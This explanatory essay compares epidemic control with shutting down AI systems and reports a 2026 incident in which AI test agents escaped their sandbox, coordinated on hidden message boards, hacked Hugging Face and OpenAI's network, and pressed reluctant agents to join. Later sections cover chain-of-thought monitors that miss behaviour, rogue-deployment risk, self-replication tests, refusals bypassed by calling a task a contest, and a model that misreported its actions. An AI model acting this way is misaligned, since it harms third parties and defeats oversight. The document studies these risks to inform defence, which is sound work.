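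Smallpox was well suited to control by vaccinating patients' contacts. Nearly every patient had an unmistakable rash and infected few people before it appeared. The virus took about twelve days to cause symptoms, so a vaccine given in the first three or four days after exposure often still prevented the disease.

For decades, Ebola had no vaccine. In 2015, towards the end of the West African epidemic, Henao-Restrepo, Camacho and colleagues tested one in Guinea and later in Sierra Leone (*Efficacy and effectiveness of an rVSV-vectored vaccine in preventing Ebola virus disease*, 2017). The vaccine, now called Ervebo, uses a different live virus to carry a surface protein from the Zaire type of Ebola.

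A day or two after a laboratory confirmed a case, a team asked the patient's community for permission and listed everyone in the ring. The ring included household members, visitors, carers and people who had prepared a body for burial, as well as neighbours and the households of the closest contacts. The team closed the list before learning whether the ring would get the vaccine at once or 21 days later. *The ring vaccination trial* explains that the trial used a delay instead of a placebo because people in Guinea and abroad found it unacceptable to leave those at risk unprotected when a promising vaccine was available.

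The researchers counted only cases that began ten days or more after the rings were randomly assigned, since a vaccine can't be expected to help someone who is already about to fall ill. There were no such cases among the 2,119 people vaccinated in the 51 immediate rings, compared with 16 among the 3,096 eligible people in the 47 delayed rings. The estimated efficacy was 100% (95% confidence interval 69% to 100%).

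That interval is wide because the 16 cases came from only seven rings. If the vaccine had no effect, all seven would fall in the delayed group by chance in about one in 200 trials. But the 16-case count compares people who accepted the vaccine with a group that includes people who might have refused it. *Alternative approaches to phase III clinical trials for vaccine efficacy and licensure* gives a smaller count of ten cases in four delayed rings, a split that would occur by chance about once in 20 trials. The interim result had also missed its preset statistical threshold when the trial's independent monitors recommended vaccinating every ring immediately. The vaccine almost certainly works, but the 100% figure is not a precise estimate of its efficacy.

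It is less certain whether the vaccine protected the unvaccinated members of a ring. Only about half the people in the immediately vaccinated rings received it. *Ring vaccination with rVSV-ZEBOV under expanded access* quotes an interim estimate of 75% protection for whole rings, but the confidence interval ran from slightly below zero to 94%.

### Ebola in 2025 and 2026

Ring vaccination requires teams that can reach patients' contacts and the contacts of those contacts. During the 2018 to 2020 Ebola outbreak in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, health workers vaccinated more than 300,000 people, and *Ebola Virus Disease in the Era of One Health and Global Preparedness* cites an early WHO estimate that the vaccine was roughly 97% effective. The outbreak still lasted almost two years. Armed attacks and mistrust kept vaccinators from reaching many of the contacts.

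Success came much faster in Bulape, a rural district in the DRC's Kasai province, where the government declared an outbreak in September 2025. The final toll was 64 cases and 45 deaths, according to ReliefWeb, a United Nations information service. Vaccinators reached 47,577 people, more than 700 for every case. *Seven Strategies Implemented in Response to the 16th Ebola Virus Disease Outbreak* (Mwamba, Angendu and colleagues, 2025) describes how they started with frontline workers, then moved to contacts and then to whole areas. When families began to distrust the treatment centre, officials made a pact with clan leaders, who promised to report cases and contacts in return for better food and free treatment of other illnesses.

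The vaccine's contribution to this result is hard to estimate because six other measures ran alongside it, but it may well have been small. Vaccination began in mid-September, and the WHO Regional Office for Africa (2025) reported no new cases after 25 September, so few recipients had ten days to build immunity before transmission stopped.

In 2026 Uganda ended an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the Zaire type of Ebola, without an approved vaccine, using only contact tracing, isolation and care. According to Xinhua's *WHO, Africa CDC declare end of Ebola outbreak in Uganda* (2026), the country had 20 confirmed cases and two deaths. Fifteen of the patients had caught the virus in the DRC and five in Uganda, so each case led to an average of 0.25 new cases.

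Across the border in the DRC, the same virus had been spreading before anyone identified it. *Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak and Cross-Border Response* (2026) dates the first alert about a cluster of deaths to 5 May and the laboratory confirmation to 15 May. By 1 July the DRC had 1,460 confirmed cases, and tracers in the two worst-affected provinces were following up about four in five known contacts. By 29 November there were 12,366 cases and 6,082 deaths, according to Xinhua's *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo* (2026). A small outbreak that officials find early may need no vaccine. Vaccines are needed most where contact tracing has fallen behind, which is also where ring vaccination is hardest to carry out.

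### What treatment does to spread

Treatment can save a patient without slowing an epidemic. R, the average number of people each patient infects, is roughly the number infected per day multiplied by the number of days the patient is infectious. Someone who infects 0.3 people a day for ten days infects three. A drug that ends infectiousness on the eighth day lowers this to 2.4, and the epidemic continues. If doctors give the same drug on the third day, R falls to 0.9 and the epidemic shrinks. A drug that keeps patients alive but still infectious could even raise R, because they have more time to infect others.

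Modern drugs suppress HIV so thoroughly that patients don't pass it on through sex, even though they aren't cured. Treatment in effect removes patients from the chain of transmission while letting them live ordinary lives, which no quarantine could do for a lifelong infection. This protection lasts only as long as the patient keeps taking the drugs and the virus doesn't become resistant to them.

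Researchers in the DRC are testing treatment and prevention separately. More than 1,000 Bundibugyo patients have joined the drug trial, and Channel Africa's *Ebola Bundibugyo treatment, prevention trials could deliver results in three weeks* (2026), drawing on Reuters, reports that 21% of participants had died, compared with about 50% in the outbreak as a whole. This difference isn't yet evidence that the drugs work, because the 21% includes patients on standard care and all participants had reached a treatment centre alive. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports that 452 of 720 recent deaths occurred outside the centres.

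Better survival may still slow the spread indirectly. Placide Mbala, who helps lead the trials, told Reuters that rumours about patients being used as guinea pigs faded when residents saw fewer coffins leaving. People who trust a treatment centre are more likely to come early, and they infect fewer relatives while they are there. The prevention trial targets spread more directly by giving antiviral drugs to more than 800 high-risk contacts to stop the virus before it takes hold. If that works, doctors could treat a ring of contacts without waiting the ten days a vaccine needs to produce immunity.

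### Sverdlovsk, 1979

Some escaped pathogens do all their harm without spreading from person to person. In the spring of 1979, workers at a military anthrax plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and nobody replaced it. The machines ran for several hours and blew spores over a ceramics factory and the neighbourhoods downwind. *Syndromic Surveillance for Influenzalike Illness in Ambulatory Care Setting* notes that the leak may have contained as little as several milligrams of spores.

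Anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, so R was close to zero from the start. There was no chain of transmission to break, and critical coverage did not apply. Dozens of people still died. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* cites Soviet reports of 66 deaths among 96 cases, while *Syndromic Surveillance* gives 68 deaths among 77 confirmed cases of inhalational anthrax. Witnesses spoke of about 105 deaths. The true number is unknown because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

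The Soviet Union had licensed a live anthrax vaccine for people in 1953. *The History of Anthrax Weaponization in the Soviet Union* describes how the vaccine's makers bred the strain to resist antibiotics, so that patients could receive the vaccine and antibiotics together. The American biologist Matthew Meselson, who investigated the outbreak with colleagues in the early 1990s, found that medical teams had given antibiotics to patients' households. From mid-April, clinics offered the vaccine to some 59,000 adults in the district, and about 80% took at least one dose. Fire crews also washed buildings and trees.

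These measures could still help people who felt well, because inhaled spores can stay in the lungs for weeks before germinating, and new cases kept appearing into May. They mostly came too late for people who were already gravely ill. Nobody knows how many lives they saved. The authorities also blamed contaminated meat and warned residents about their food, although people had inhaled the spores.

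### How long a vaccine takes

Chinese scientists published the genome of SARS-CoV-2 on 11 January 2020. Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, on 2 December, 326 days later. The previous fastest vaccine, for mumps, took about four years. Designing the vaccines took very little of this time. Moderna gave its first volunteer a dose on day 65, and the large efficacy trials by Moderna and Pfizer began on day 198. Most of the remaining months went on recruiting tens of thousands of people and waiting until enough of them had caught the virus to compare the vaccinated and placebo groups.

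Vaccination saved millions of lives, although estimates of how many differ widely. Modellers at Imperial College London calculated that it prevented 14.4 million COVID-19 deaths in its first year, or 19.8 million if they counted excess deaths that countries had not recorded as COVID-19. A group led by John Ioannidis at Stanford later estimated only about 2.5 million from 2020 to 2024, assuming a less deadly virus and a less effective vaccine. All three figures depend on a guess about what would have happened without vaccines. The wait for a vaccine was harmful on any estimate, as recorded deaths worldwide rose from about 170,000 on day 100 to about 1.5 million on the day of the British authorisation.

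Governments and industry have since adopted the *100 Days Mission*, which aims to have safe and effective tests, treatments and vaccines within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. Its monitoring body, the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, reported in January 2026 that this is not possible in many regions, according to Health Policy Watch's *Geopolitical risk is undermining global pandemic preparedness*. ANRS MIE's *Launch of the 5th IPPS Implementation Report of the 100 Days Mission* (2026) lists uneven investment and a stagnant pipeline of new products among the obstacles. The secretariat will operate only until March 2027 (GloPID-R, 2026).

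The Bundibugyo outbreak soon provided a real test. Scientists had known of the virus since 2007, but Gavi's *Can two new vaccines help turn the tide against Bundibugyo Ebola?* (2026) explains that they prioritised the more common Zaire type. Epicentre's *First participant vaccinated in pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial in DRC* (2026) records that the efficacy trial, Tumaini, gave its first dose on 26 October. This was day 164 after the outbreak was declared, and the vaccine was Ervebo, whose effect on Bundibugyo is unknown. CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026) reports that a vaccine made for this virus followed on 30 November. This was day 199, almost exactly as late as the start of the large COVID-19 trials. Results are due in 2027.

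The manufacturer had already made about 620,000 doses by then, so supply was not the only problem. WHO had counted 5,794 confirmed cases by 26 August, three days after the 100-day mark, and the total more than doubled before the new vaccine entered the trial.

Even a hundred days is a long time for an epidemic to grow unchecked, so quarantine and isolation would still have to keep case numbers down until a vaccine is ready.

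### Eradication and proof of absence

*Eradication* means bringing infections to zero worldwide and keeping them there without further vaccination. Only smallpox in humans and rinderpest in cattle have been eradicated. Smallpox had no animal host and no long-term carriers, its rash made cases easy to recognize, and a cheap, stable vaccine gave lasting protection. Most other diseases don't meet all of these conditions.

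The last person to catch smallpox naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia, in October 1977. As proof of eradication, WHO required at least two years without a case, under surveillance good enough to have found one. International commissions inspected countries' records and searched villages, laboratories tested samples from suspicious rashes, and WHO offered a $1,000 reward for a genuine case. A global commission certified eradication in December 1979, and the World Health Assembly endorsed it in May 1980.

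How long officials must wait depends on how often an infection causes recognisable illness. Only about one polio infection in 200 causes paralysis. The chance that 200 infections cause no paralysis is 0.995²⁰⁰, or 37%, and it falls below 5% only after about 600 infections. Polio could therefore infect hundreds of people in a district that appears free of it, whereas smallpox would be hard to miss after two or three infections.

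For Ebola, officials wait 42 days after the last patient recovers or is buried before declaring an outbreak over. That is twice the longest usual incubation period, long enough to rule out an ordinary chain of transmission, but a survivor may still carry the virus. Guinea was declared free of Ebola on 29 December 2015 and had new cases the following March. Mwamba and colleagues note that the strain in another Guinean outbreak, in 2021, was so similar to earlier ones that the virus had probably lain latent in a person.

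Smallpox came back once, in August 1978, when Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, fell ill with it. She worked above a laboratory that studied the virus, though how it reached her is still disputed. She died, and her mother caught the disease but survived. Officials quarantined hundreds of contacts, and the disease spread no further. Governments later agreed to keep the virus at only two sites, one in the United States and one in Russia. In 2014 staff clearing a storeroom near Washington found forgotten vials from the 1950s, some of which still held live virus. The 1979 certificate of eradication remained correct, because it covered only transmission among people.

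Anthrax spores can survive in soil for decades without being frozen. During the Second World War, British scientists exploded anthrax bombs beside tethered sheep on Gruinard, a small island off the Scottish coast, and the government then closed it to the public. With no visitors to infect, the spores caused no human cases, but they stayed alive. In 1986 contractors removed the worst of the topsoil and soaked the contaminated ground with formaldehyde in seawater. A flock of sheep later grazed there without falling ill, and in 1990, 48 years after the first tests, a government minister took down the island's warning sign.

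## Shutting down an AI system that still runs on its developer's machines

An AI agent whose weights have not left its developer's servers needs those servers for every command it issues, so when the developer stops the model, any attack it is carrying out stops too, wherever the victim is. Medicine has no equivalent. Isolation separates a patient from other people, but the virus goes on multiplying in the patient's body, and a vaccine does little for someone who is already ill.

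### What a shutdown consists of

*The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, from Axios, explains that the strongest AI systems run on many machines at once, so no single switch turns them off. The developer's staff have to do several things to shut one down.

The developer's staff end the *processes* (running programs) for both the model and the software that carries out its commands. They also block new launches, because an automatic scheduler may otherwise restart the job. They revoke *credentials*, the passwords, keys and tokens that open other systems. A stolen password keeps working after the agent that stole it has stopped, and another agent or a criminal could use it. They cut the affected machines off from the network and usually wipe and reinstall them, in case the agent left software behind. Then investigators go through the logs to find out what the agent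 accessed or changed.

Ordinary businesses can already buy tools that do part of this. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch". According to Axios, it lets an operator halt a single request, session or agent, or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent would need to continue.

Ending a process can take seconds, and little is lost beyond the unfinished work. Isolating a patient means persuading them to stay at home for ten days and bringing them food, and shutdown requires neither. Shutdown can also be more complete than any medical remedy. Isolation that is 90% effective still lets through a tenth of later transmission, whereas a developer who turns off every server in a cluster ends every copy running there, including copies nobody has noticed. R falls to zero in one step, without contact tracing. In practice, companies would rather stop only the misbehaving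 jobs, because other people are using the same servers, and to do that they have to identify those jobs.

Shutting down an AI system doesn't undo the harm it has already done. Even a perfect shutdown on the eighth day leaves eight days of harm, just as perfect isolation of patients doesn't prevent transmission before symptoms. The result therefore depends heavily on when somebody notices the problem and whether that person decides to act.

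### Eight weeks of warnings

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case in which a developer shut down an AI system that was still running on its own machines. The attack began during tests on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran its models on these tasks in sandboxes, with some safeguards turned off to measure the models' full ability. Most of the agents involved used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. This model was about as large as the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

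The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. But they could install software packages from a shared service called Artifactory, and they found ways to use it to reach the internet and leave messages for one another. OpenAI's technical report on the incident traces much of this to tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages came from those 198.

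OpenAI's staff saw parts of this long before they began to shut the runs down at 17:37 UTC on 19 July. The last column of the table shows how much time passed between each signal and the start of the shutdown.

| Signal | Response | Time until shutdown began |
|---|---|---|
| Late May: a team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet | The news does not reach the people who lead the response in July | Nearly 8 weeks |
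| 27 June: an alert about network scanning | Responders trace it to ExploitGym and let the run continue | 22 days |
| 5 July: an alert after heavy agent traffic crashes Artifactory | Responders find that agents had taken control of the service, and rebuild it | 14 days |
| 16 July: Hugging Face announces that an unknown AI system has attacked it | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data are affected | 3 days |
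| 19 July, 12:03 UTC: an alert about unusual use of Artifactory credentials | Responders investigate and begin stopping runs | 5 hours 34 minutes |

The decision of 27 June to let the run continue looks worst in hindsight. Responders already knew that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. They may have thought that hacking was to be expected in a hacking test. Doctors in Taipei made a similar mistake with the SARS patient at Hoping Hospital in 2003, when the evidence was also available but didn't fit what they were looking for.

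The response on 5 July was much more serious but still failed. OpenAI took Artifactory offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw they had used and reported it to the manufacturer. Rebuilding the service also erased the message board. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the end of the next day agents had found another route to the internet and set up a new board. OpenAI had cleaned the service but had not changed the research model, which had been in training while the earlier board and internet access existed. Agents running on it looked for the same things again.

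Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to notice and act on several warnings. OpenAI more or less agrees, conceding in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals should have led it to respond sooner.

### The attack, 8 to 13 July

Three researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and reasoning. Their findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

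Three hours after the first message on the main new board, 53 agents had posted there. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had started these agents itself, along with tens of thousands of others that never used the board. The behaviour spread from one agent to another without the agents copying themselves. For example, one agent paused after noting that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised, but went ahead after another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some agents refused to take part, but METR found that over 90% joined in among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began.

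OpenAI says the agents carried out the attack to find solutions to their tasks, but METR concludes that they mainly sought information about the automatic grading, because they believed it would check how they had obtained their answers. METR's account seems better supported, since many of the agents had already worked out the answers. OpenAI wasn't running any such check, so the attack gained the agents nothing.

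On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face passwords and keys that their owners had left exposed on the internet, and posted them on the board. Early on 11 July agents extracted internal secrets from one of Hugging Face's servers, and that afternoon they ran their first commands there. Less than 13 hours later they had administrator-level control in several of the company's computer clusters.

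At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR's analysis had identified as the main coordinators of the attack. METR doesn't know why, but it thinks some outside process ended the runs, because the agents had not been discussing a time when many of them would run out of budget at once. OpenAI's published timeline doesn't mention the event.

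Whatever caused the most active agents to stop, their loss was in effect a test of partial shutdown. Traffic on the board fell a good deal, but that afternoon the remaining agents collected more credentials from Hugging Face servers in four regions, and shortly after midnight they downloaded its source code. The stopped agents had left their notes and stolen keys on the board, where any agent still running could use them. Isolating the few patients who infect the most people can bring R below 1 and end an outbreak, but here losing the most active agents only slowed the activity.

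Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days later, reports that the company closed the flaws the attacker had used, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. To work out what had happened, the company used its own AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models it tried first refused the work because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it used an open-weight model on its own servers.

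Hugging Face did all this without knowing whose model it was dealing with. It could lock the agents out but not shut them down. Agents at OpenAI kept running, and from 13 to 19 July they worked their way into OpenAI's internal network.

### The shutdown, 19 to 29 July

The intruders of 19 July included agents from a separate test, running on another internal model. These agents found material that earlier agents had left in a part of Artifactory that anyone on the network could read. It included the key that the service used to sign administrator credentials. With that key the agents could issue themselves new credentials at any time, so revoking their existing ones would do little good, and they didn't need to keep hidden software running to get back in.

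The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In between, the agents kept going. At 14:43 they were reading 956 passwords and keys from OpenAI's store of secrets, at 15:59 they took control of a machine outside their sandbox, and at 16:48 they created another administrator account. The response was still much faster than the detection, since about 97% of the time from the first leak at Hugging Face on 11 July to the first stopped run had passed before the alert.

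In the first hours of 20 July, responders ended six programs that the agents had launched, disabled 311 Artifactory directories that had served as message boards and removed 22 administrator accounts. They also found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside company. When OpenAI reported the credentials, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the attack, and the two companies discovered that they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI blocked all runs of ExploitGym and cut most of the research systems' connections to the internet. It announced its involvement on 21 July.

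Dealing with the model itself took longer. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down every job using that family of research models and had locked the weights. Two days later OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. On 29 July, however, staff shut down one more *checkpoint* from the same family, a version of a model saved partway through training. They had missed it because it had so little traffic. OpenAI owned all the machines and needed nobody's permission to search them, yet it took ten days to find this last copy. The smallpox vials in the storeroom near Washington had similarly gone unnoticed because nobody was using them.

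Ten days is still very fast by medical standards. After Ebola stops spreading, officials wait another 42 days before they declare the outbreak over.

OpenAI kept the model but moved its checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began replacing the encryption keys. Governments similarly kept some smallpox virus in secure laboratories after the disease was eradicated.

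### What nobody could undo

OpenAI's report describes stolen credentials, code and data, but no theft of the company's own model weights. Turning off OpenAI's machines was therefore enough to stop the agents.

The theft of code and data could not be undone. Agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and taken private test data, including one file of 731 megabytes. They had also placed some private data in public repositories. Deleting it there does not remove copies that strangers may already have downloaded. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts, and OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

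Both companies also lost working time. Hugging Face's teams responded around the clock, and OpenAI paused the later stages of training for the models it was preparing to release. Its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold at the end of August. These losses were smaller than those of the 2004 Beijing laboratory escape, which killed one person.

### What outsiders have checked

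METR and Redwood took no payment from OpenAI, but they accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the data. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report, but METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. The three researchers had six days to review more than a thousand very long transcripts, and they used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to do most of the reading. The researchers warn that those agents made errors and may have described their fellow agents too charitably.

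The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material came from 7 July onwards. It therefore ended six days before the shutdown began. When METR published its report on 26 August, the following were all outside its scope:

- the earlier incidents during training
- the break-in to OpenAI's own network that continued after 13 July
- the full extent of the security damage
- how well OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation and its repairs worked

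The evidence about the attack is fairly strong, but the evidence about the recovery comes from OpenAI. The security company CrowdStrike validated key findings, but OpenAI had engaged it. No independent investigator had confirmed that the agents left nothing behind in OpenAI's systems, or that the checkpoint of 29 July was the last. By comparison, WHO did not rely on countries' own reports alone when it certified the end of smallpox.

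### Noticing sooner

Anthropic took even longer to notice one of its own incidents. In July 2026 it searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. The search missed some transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. None of the runs had lasted longer than about 34 hours, so there was nothing left to shut down, and Anthropic could only notify the victims, about seven months late. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious.

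A company can search its records like this because software leaves a written trail. Epidemiologists have no comparable transcript of a patient's contacts. But a search of old transcripts comes after the harm, so a company that wants to prevent harm has to read them while the agent is still working.

In *chain-of-thought monitoring*, a second AI model reads the reasoning that the most capable models write out before they act, and alerts staff to anything suspicious. OpenAI already used it for many of its training runs and for most of its employees' coding agents, but not for the tests in which the incident occurred. The company now requires it whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. Anthropic and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) have both found that monitors miss some harmful behaviour.

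OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The breach began on 11 July and the actual alert came on 19 July, so the warning would have come more than nine days earlier. Someone could then have prevented the attack by stopping the runs. The estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI made it after studying the incident in detail. An unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour might take longer to recognise.

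Under another new rule at OpenAI, the most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If the responders can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This shifts the burden of proof from those who want to stop a run to those who want it to continue. OpenAI is also building tools that end a test if nobody answers the page, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases.

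If the rule had applied to the alert of 19 July, responders paged at 12:03 would have paused the runs by 12:33, about two hours before the agents were reading the 956 secrets. It is less clear how the rule would have changed the response on 27 June, because the responders that day quickly found out what was going on and judged it acceptable. Under the new rule, they might have called the alert a false alarm and let the run continue, unless somebody had already defined what counts as a false alarm. OpenAI says it is writing such definitions, with set severity levels and a named team for each decision.

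A pause is also much less disruptive than a quarantine. If the alarm is false, researchers lose some computing time. Nearly all the people Taiwan quarantined in 2003 turned out not to have SARS, and each lost days of ordinary life. A company can therefore tolerate many more false alarms than a health ministry can, although researchers under pressure to finish a test may disagree.

### Surviving a serious attempt at shutdown

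In all these incidents the developer had started the runs itself, and the agents misused the access they had. A worse case would be a *rogue deployment*, METR's term for a set of agents that run autonomously without any human's knowledge or permission. Such a deployment could run on a company's own servers, unlike a copy on outside machines.

METR studied the risk of AI agents starting rogue deployments inside the companies that develop them in its first *Frontier Risk Report*, published in spring 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used them. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden one of significant size from an active investigation or made it robust against a high-priority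 effort to shut it down.

METR's evidence came from six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges, reports of past incidents and information from the companies. Agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting an opponent's moves, which are the skills a rogue deployment would need to survive a search. On hard tasks, they often deceived people or overstepped their limits to get the work done. Outside artificial scenarios, though, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power.

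The events of July fit both parts of the conclusion. Agents kept up unauthorised activity for weeks while people investigated it only occasionally, and it ended within hours once OpenAI made stopping it a priority. This is only moderate support, because the agents were trying to get a passing score, and the shutdown did not test what would happen if they had tried to survive it. By 19 July they also had administrator control of an OpenAI cluster, the kind of access needed to launch programs there unnoticed.

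METR's conclusion describes the models of early 2026, and METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. OpenAI has since said that its newer Astra models may have critical hacking abilities, so it requires monitoring whenever they use tools. METR also believes that in the July incident, the agents on the board together reached several goals that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. A test of single agents could easily miss this ability.

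Newer models have not always behaved better. Anthropic rebuilt one of its incidents as a simulation, in which Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. OpenAI, however, cancelled the October release of a new model because it had become less honest about what it had or hadn't done and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, according to a Wall Street Journal report recounted in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026). Neither fault would keep a model running after someone had ended its processes. But people would have more occasions to shut down a model that goes ahead without permission, and they would find it harder to learn what a model had touched if it misreported its actions.

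## How a copied AI system spreads and how fast copies must be removed

OpenAI could end the July 2026 attack by turning off its own machines, because its models' weights had never left them. If the weights had been running elsewhere, the company would have had to find every machine that held them, while each copy could keep making more. Whether the copies spread or die out depends on how fast they replicate and how fast they are removed.

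### What a copy needs

A running copy needs the weights file, electricity, and access to hardware with enough memory to hold the weights. Somebody has to pay for that access or steal it. To act as an agent, the copy also needs its surrounding program and a prompt, but both are tiny compared with the weights.

Memory is usually the tightest limit. Each of the numbers in the file, called *parameters*, takes up half a byte to two bytes, depending on how precisely the file records it. A model with 27 billion parameters needs roughly 14 to 54 gigabytes, plus some working memory. At the low end, it fits on an expensive graphics card for a home computer.

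The most capable models are far larger. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that some may have more than 5 trillion parameters, and that models of this size have to run in data centres. At one byte per parameter, a 5-trillion-parameter model takes up 5,000 gigabytes. Holding it in memory requires at least 63 data-centre graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most AI models) with 80 gigabytes each, and sending it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 11 hours. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* expect moving even hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network to look suspicious. One of them, Watkins, thinks a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos can't yet replicate itself because it needs too many resources.

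Small models can run almost anywhere, but they are slower or less able. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, ran a one-billion-parameter model on a cheap single-board computer that already controlled part of a house. The model's file took up 768 megabytes, and it wrote about 13 *tokens* (words or pieces of words) a second, faster than Saxton reads. The model passed six of eight simple checks. In one it failed, it tried to switch on a garage light that was not on its list of permitted devices.

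The table sets these cases beside the hardware from two replication experiments described below.

| Model size (parameters) | Hardware | Speed or price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | One single-board computer with 4 GB of memory | 13 tokens a second |
| 26 billion | 15 Android TV boxes with 4 GB each, about $825 in all | 0.39 tokens a second |
| 27 billion | One data-centre GPU with 80 GB | $1–2 an hour to rent |
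| 122 billion | Two newer data-centre GPUs with 80 GB each | $5–8 an hour to rent |
| 5 trillion | At least 63 GPUs with 80 GB each, at one byte per parameter | Needs a data centre |

A copy on a single rented GPU costs $24 to $48 a day, so ten thousand copies would have to bring in at least $240,000 a day, legally or illegally, to cover their rent. A copy on stolen hardware pays no rent, but it loses the hardware when the owner notices.

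A copy of a frontier model could therefore run only in data centres, and only after somebody had stolen its weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model of 30 billion parameters, and a great many machines could run it, but it may not be capable enough to spread.

### From separate skills to a complete copy

The first systematic tests measured the necessary skills separately. In 2025 Black, Stickland and colleagues published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 families, for the UK's AI Security Institute. The tasks covered obtaining money and computers, getting weights out of a developer's systems, installing a model on new machines, and keeping it running there. None of the five leading models tested posed a credible threat of replicating itself, but they succeeded at many of the steps involved and were improving quickly. The institute reported that the models were better at obtaining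 compute than at copying themselves onto it and keeping their access. It also warned that the harm from autonomous replication might be especially difficult to reverse.

A model that passes a separate test of each step in copying may still fail to complete the full process. If copying takes eight steps and a model succeeds at each 90% of the time, it completes all eight in 43% of attempts.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the whole sequence at Palisade Research, an American organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities. In each run, an agent on one machine received a single prompt and had to break into a second machine, move a model's weights and agent program onto it, and start the model there. A run succeeded if the new copy answered test questions. The agents had no human help, but the prompt told them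 what to do and where to find the target.

| Attacking model | Weights it copied | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 | 33% |
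| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | Its own | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | Its own | 16 of 48 | 33% |

These rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, and the larger Qwen model in 77 of 124. Refusals are weak protection in an open-weight model because its user can train them away, and Air and colleagues found that presenting the task as a hacking contest or a safety test could get around them.

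The rise from 6% to 81% in less than a year came almost entirely from better copying rather than better hacking. Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 runs but copied the weights to it in only eight. Breaking in was easy because each target had one simple, deliberately planted flaw, stored login details where the agent could find them, and had none of the defences that real companies use. The study is therefore good evidence that an agent with control of a suitable machine can now install a working model on it, but much weaker evidence about how often an agent could gain control of a real company's server.

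The Claude and GPT agents also copied a stand-in, Qwen, because their own weights stay on their developers' servers. The new copy then attacks with Qwen's abilities, so the 81% applies only to the first generation. Air and colleagues treat that figure as an upper bound on what open-weight models will achieve as they approach today's leading models.

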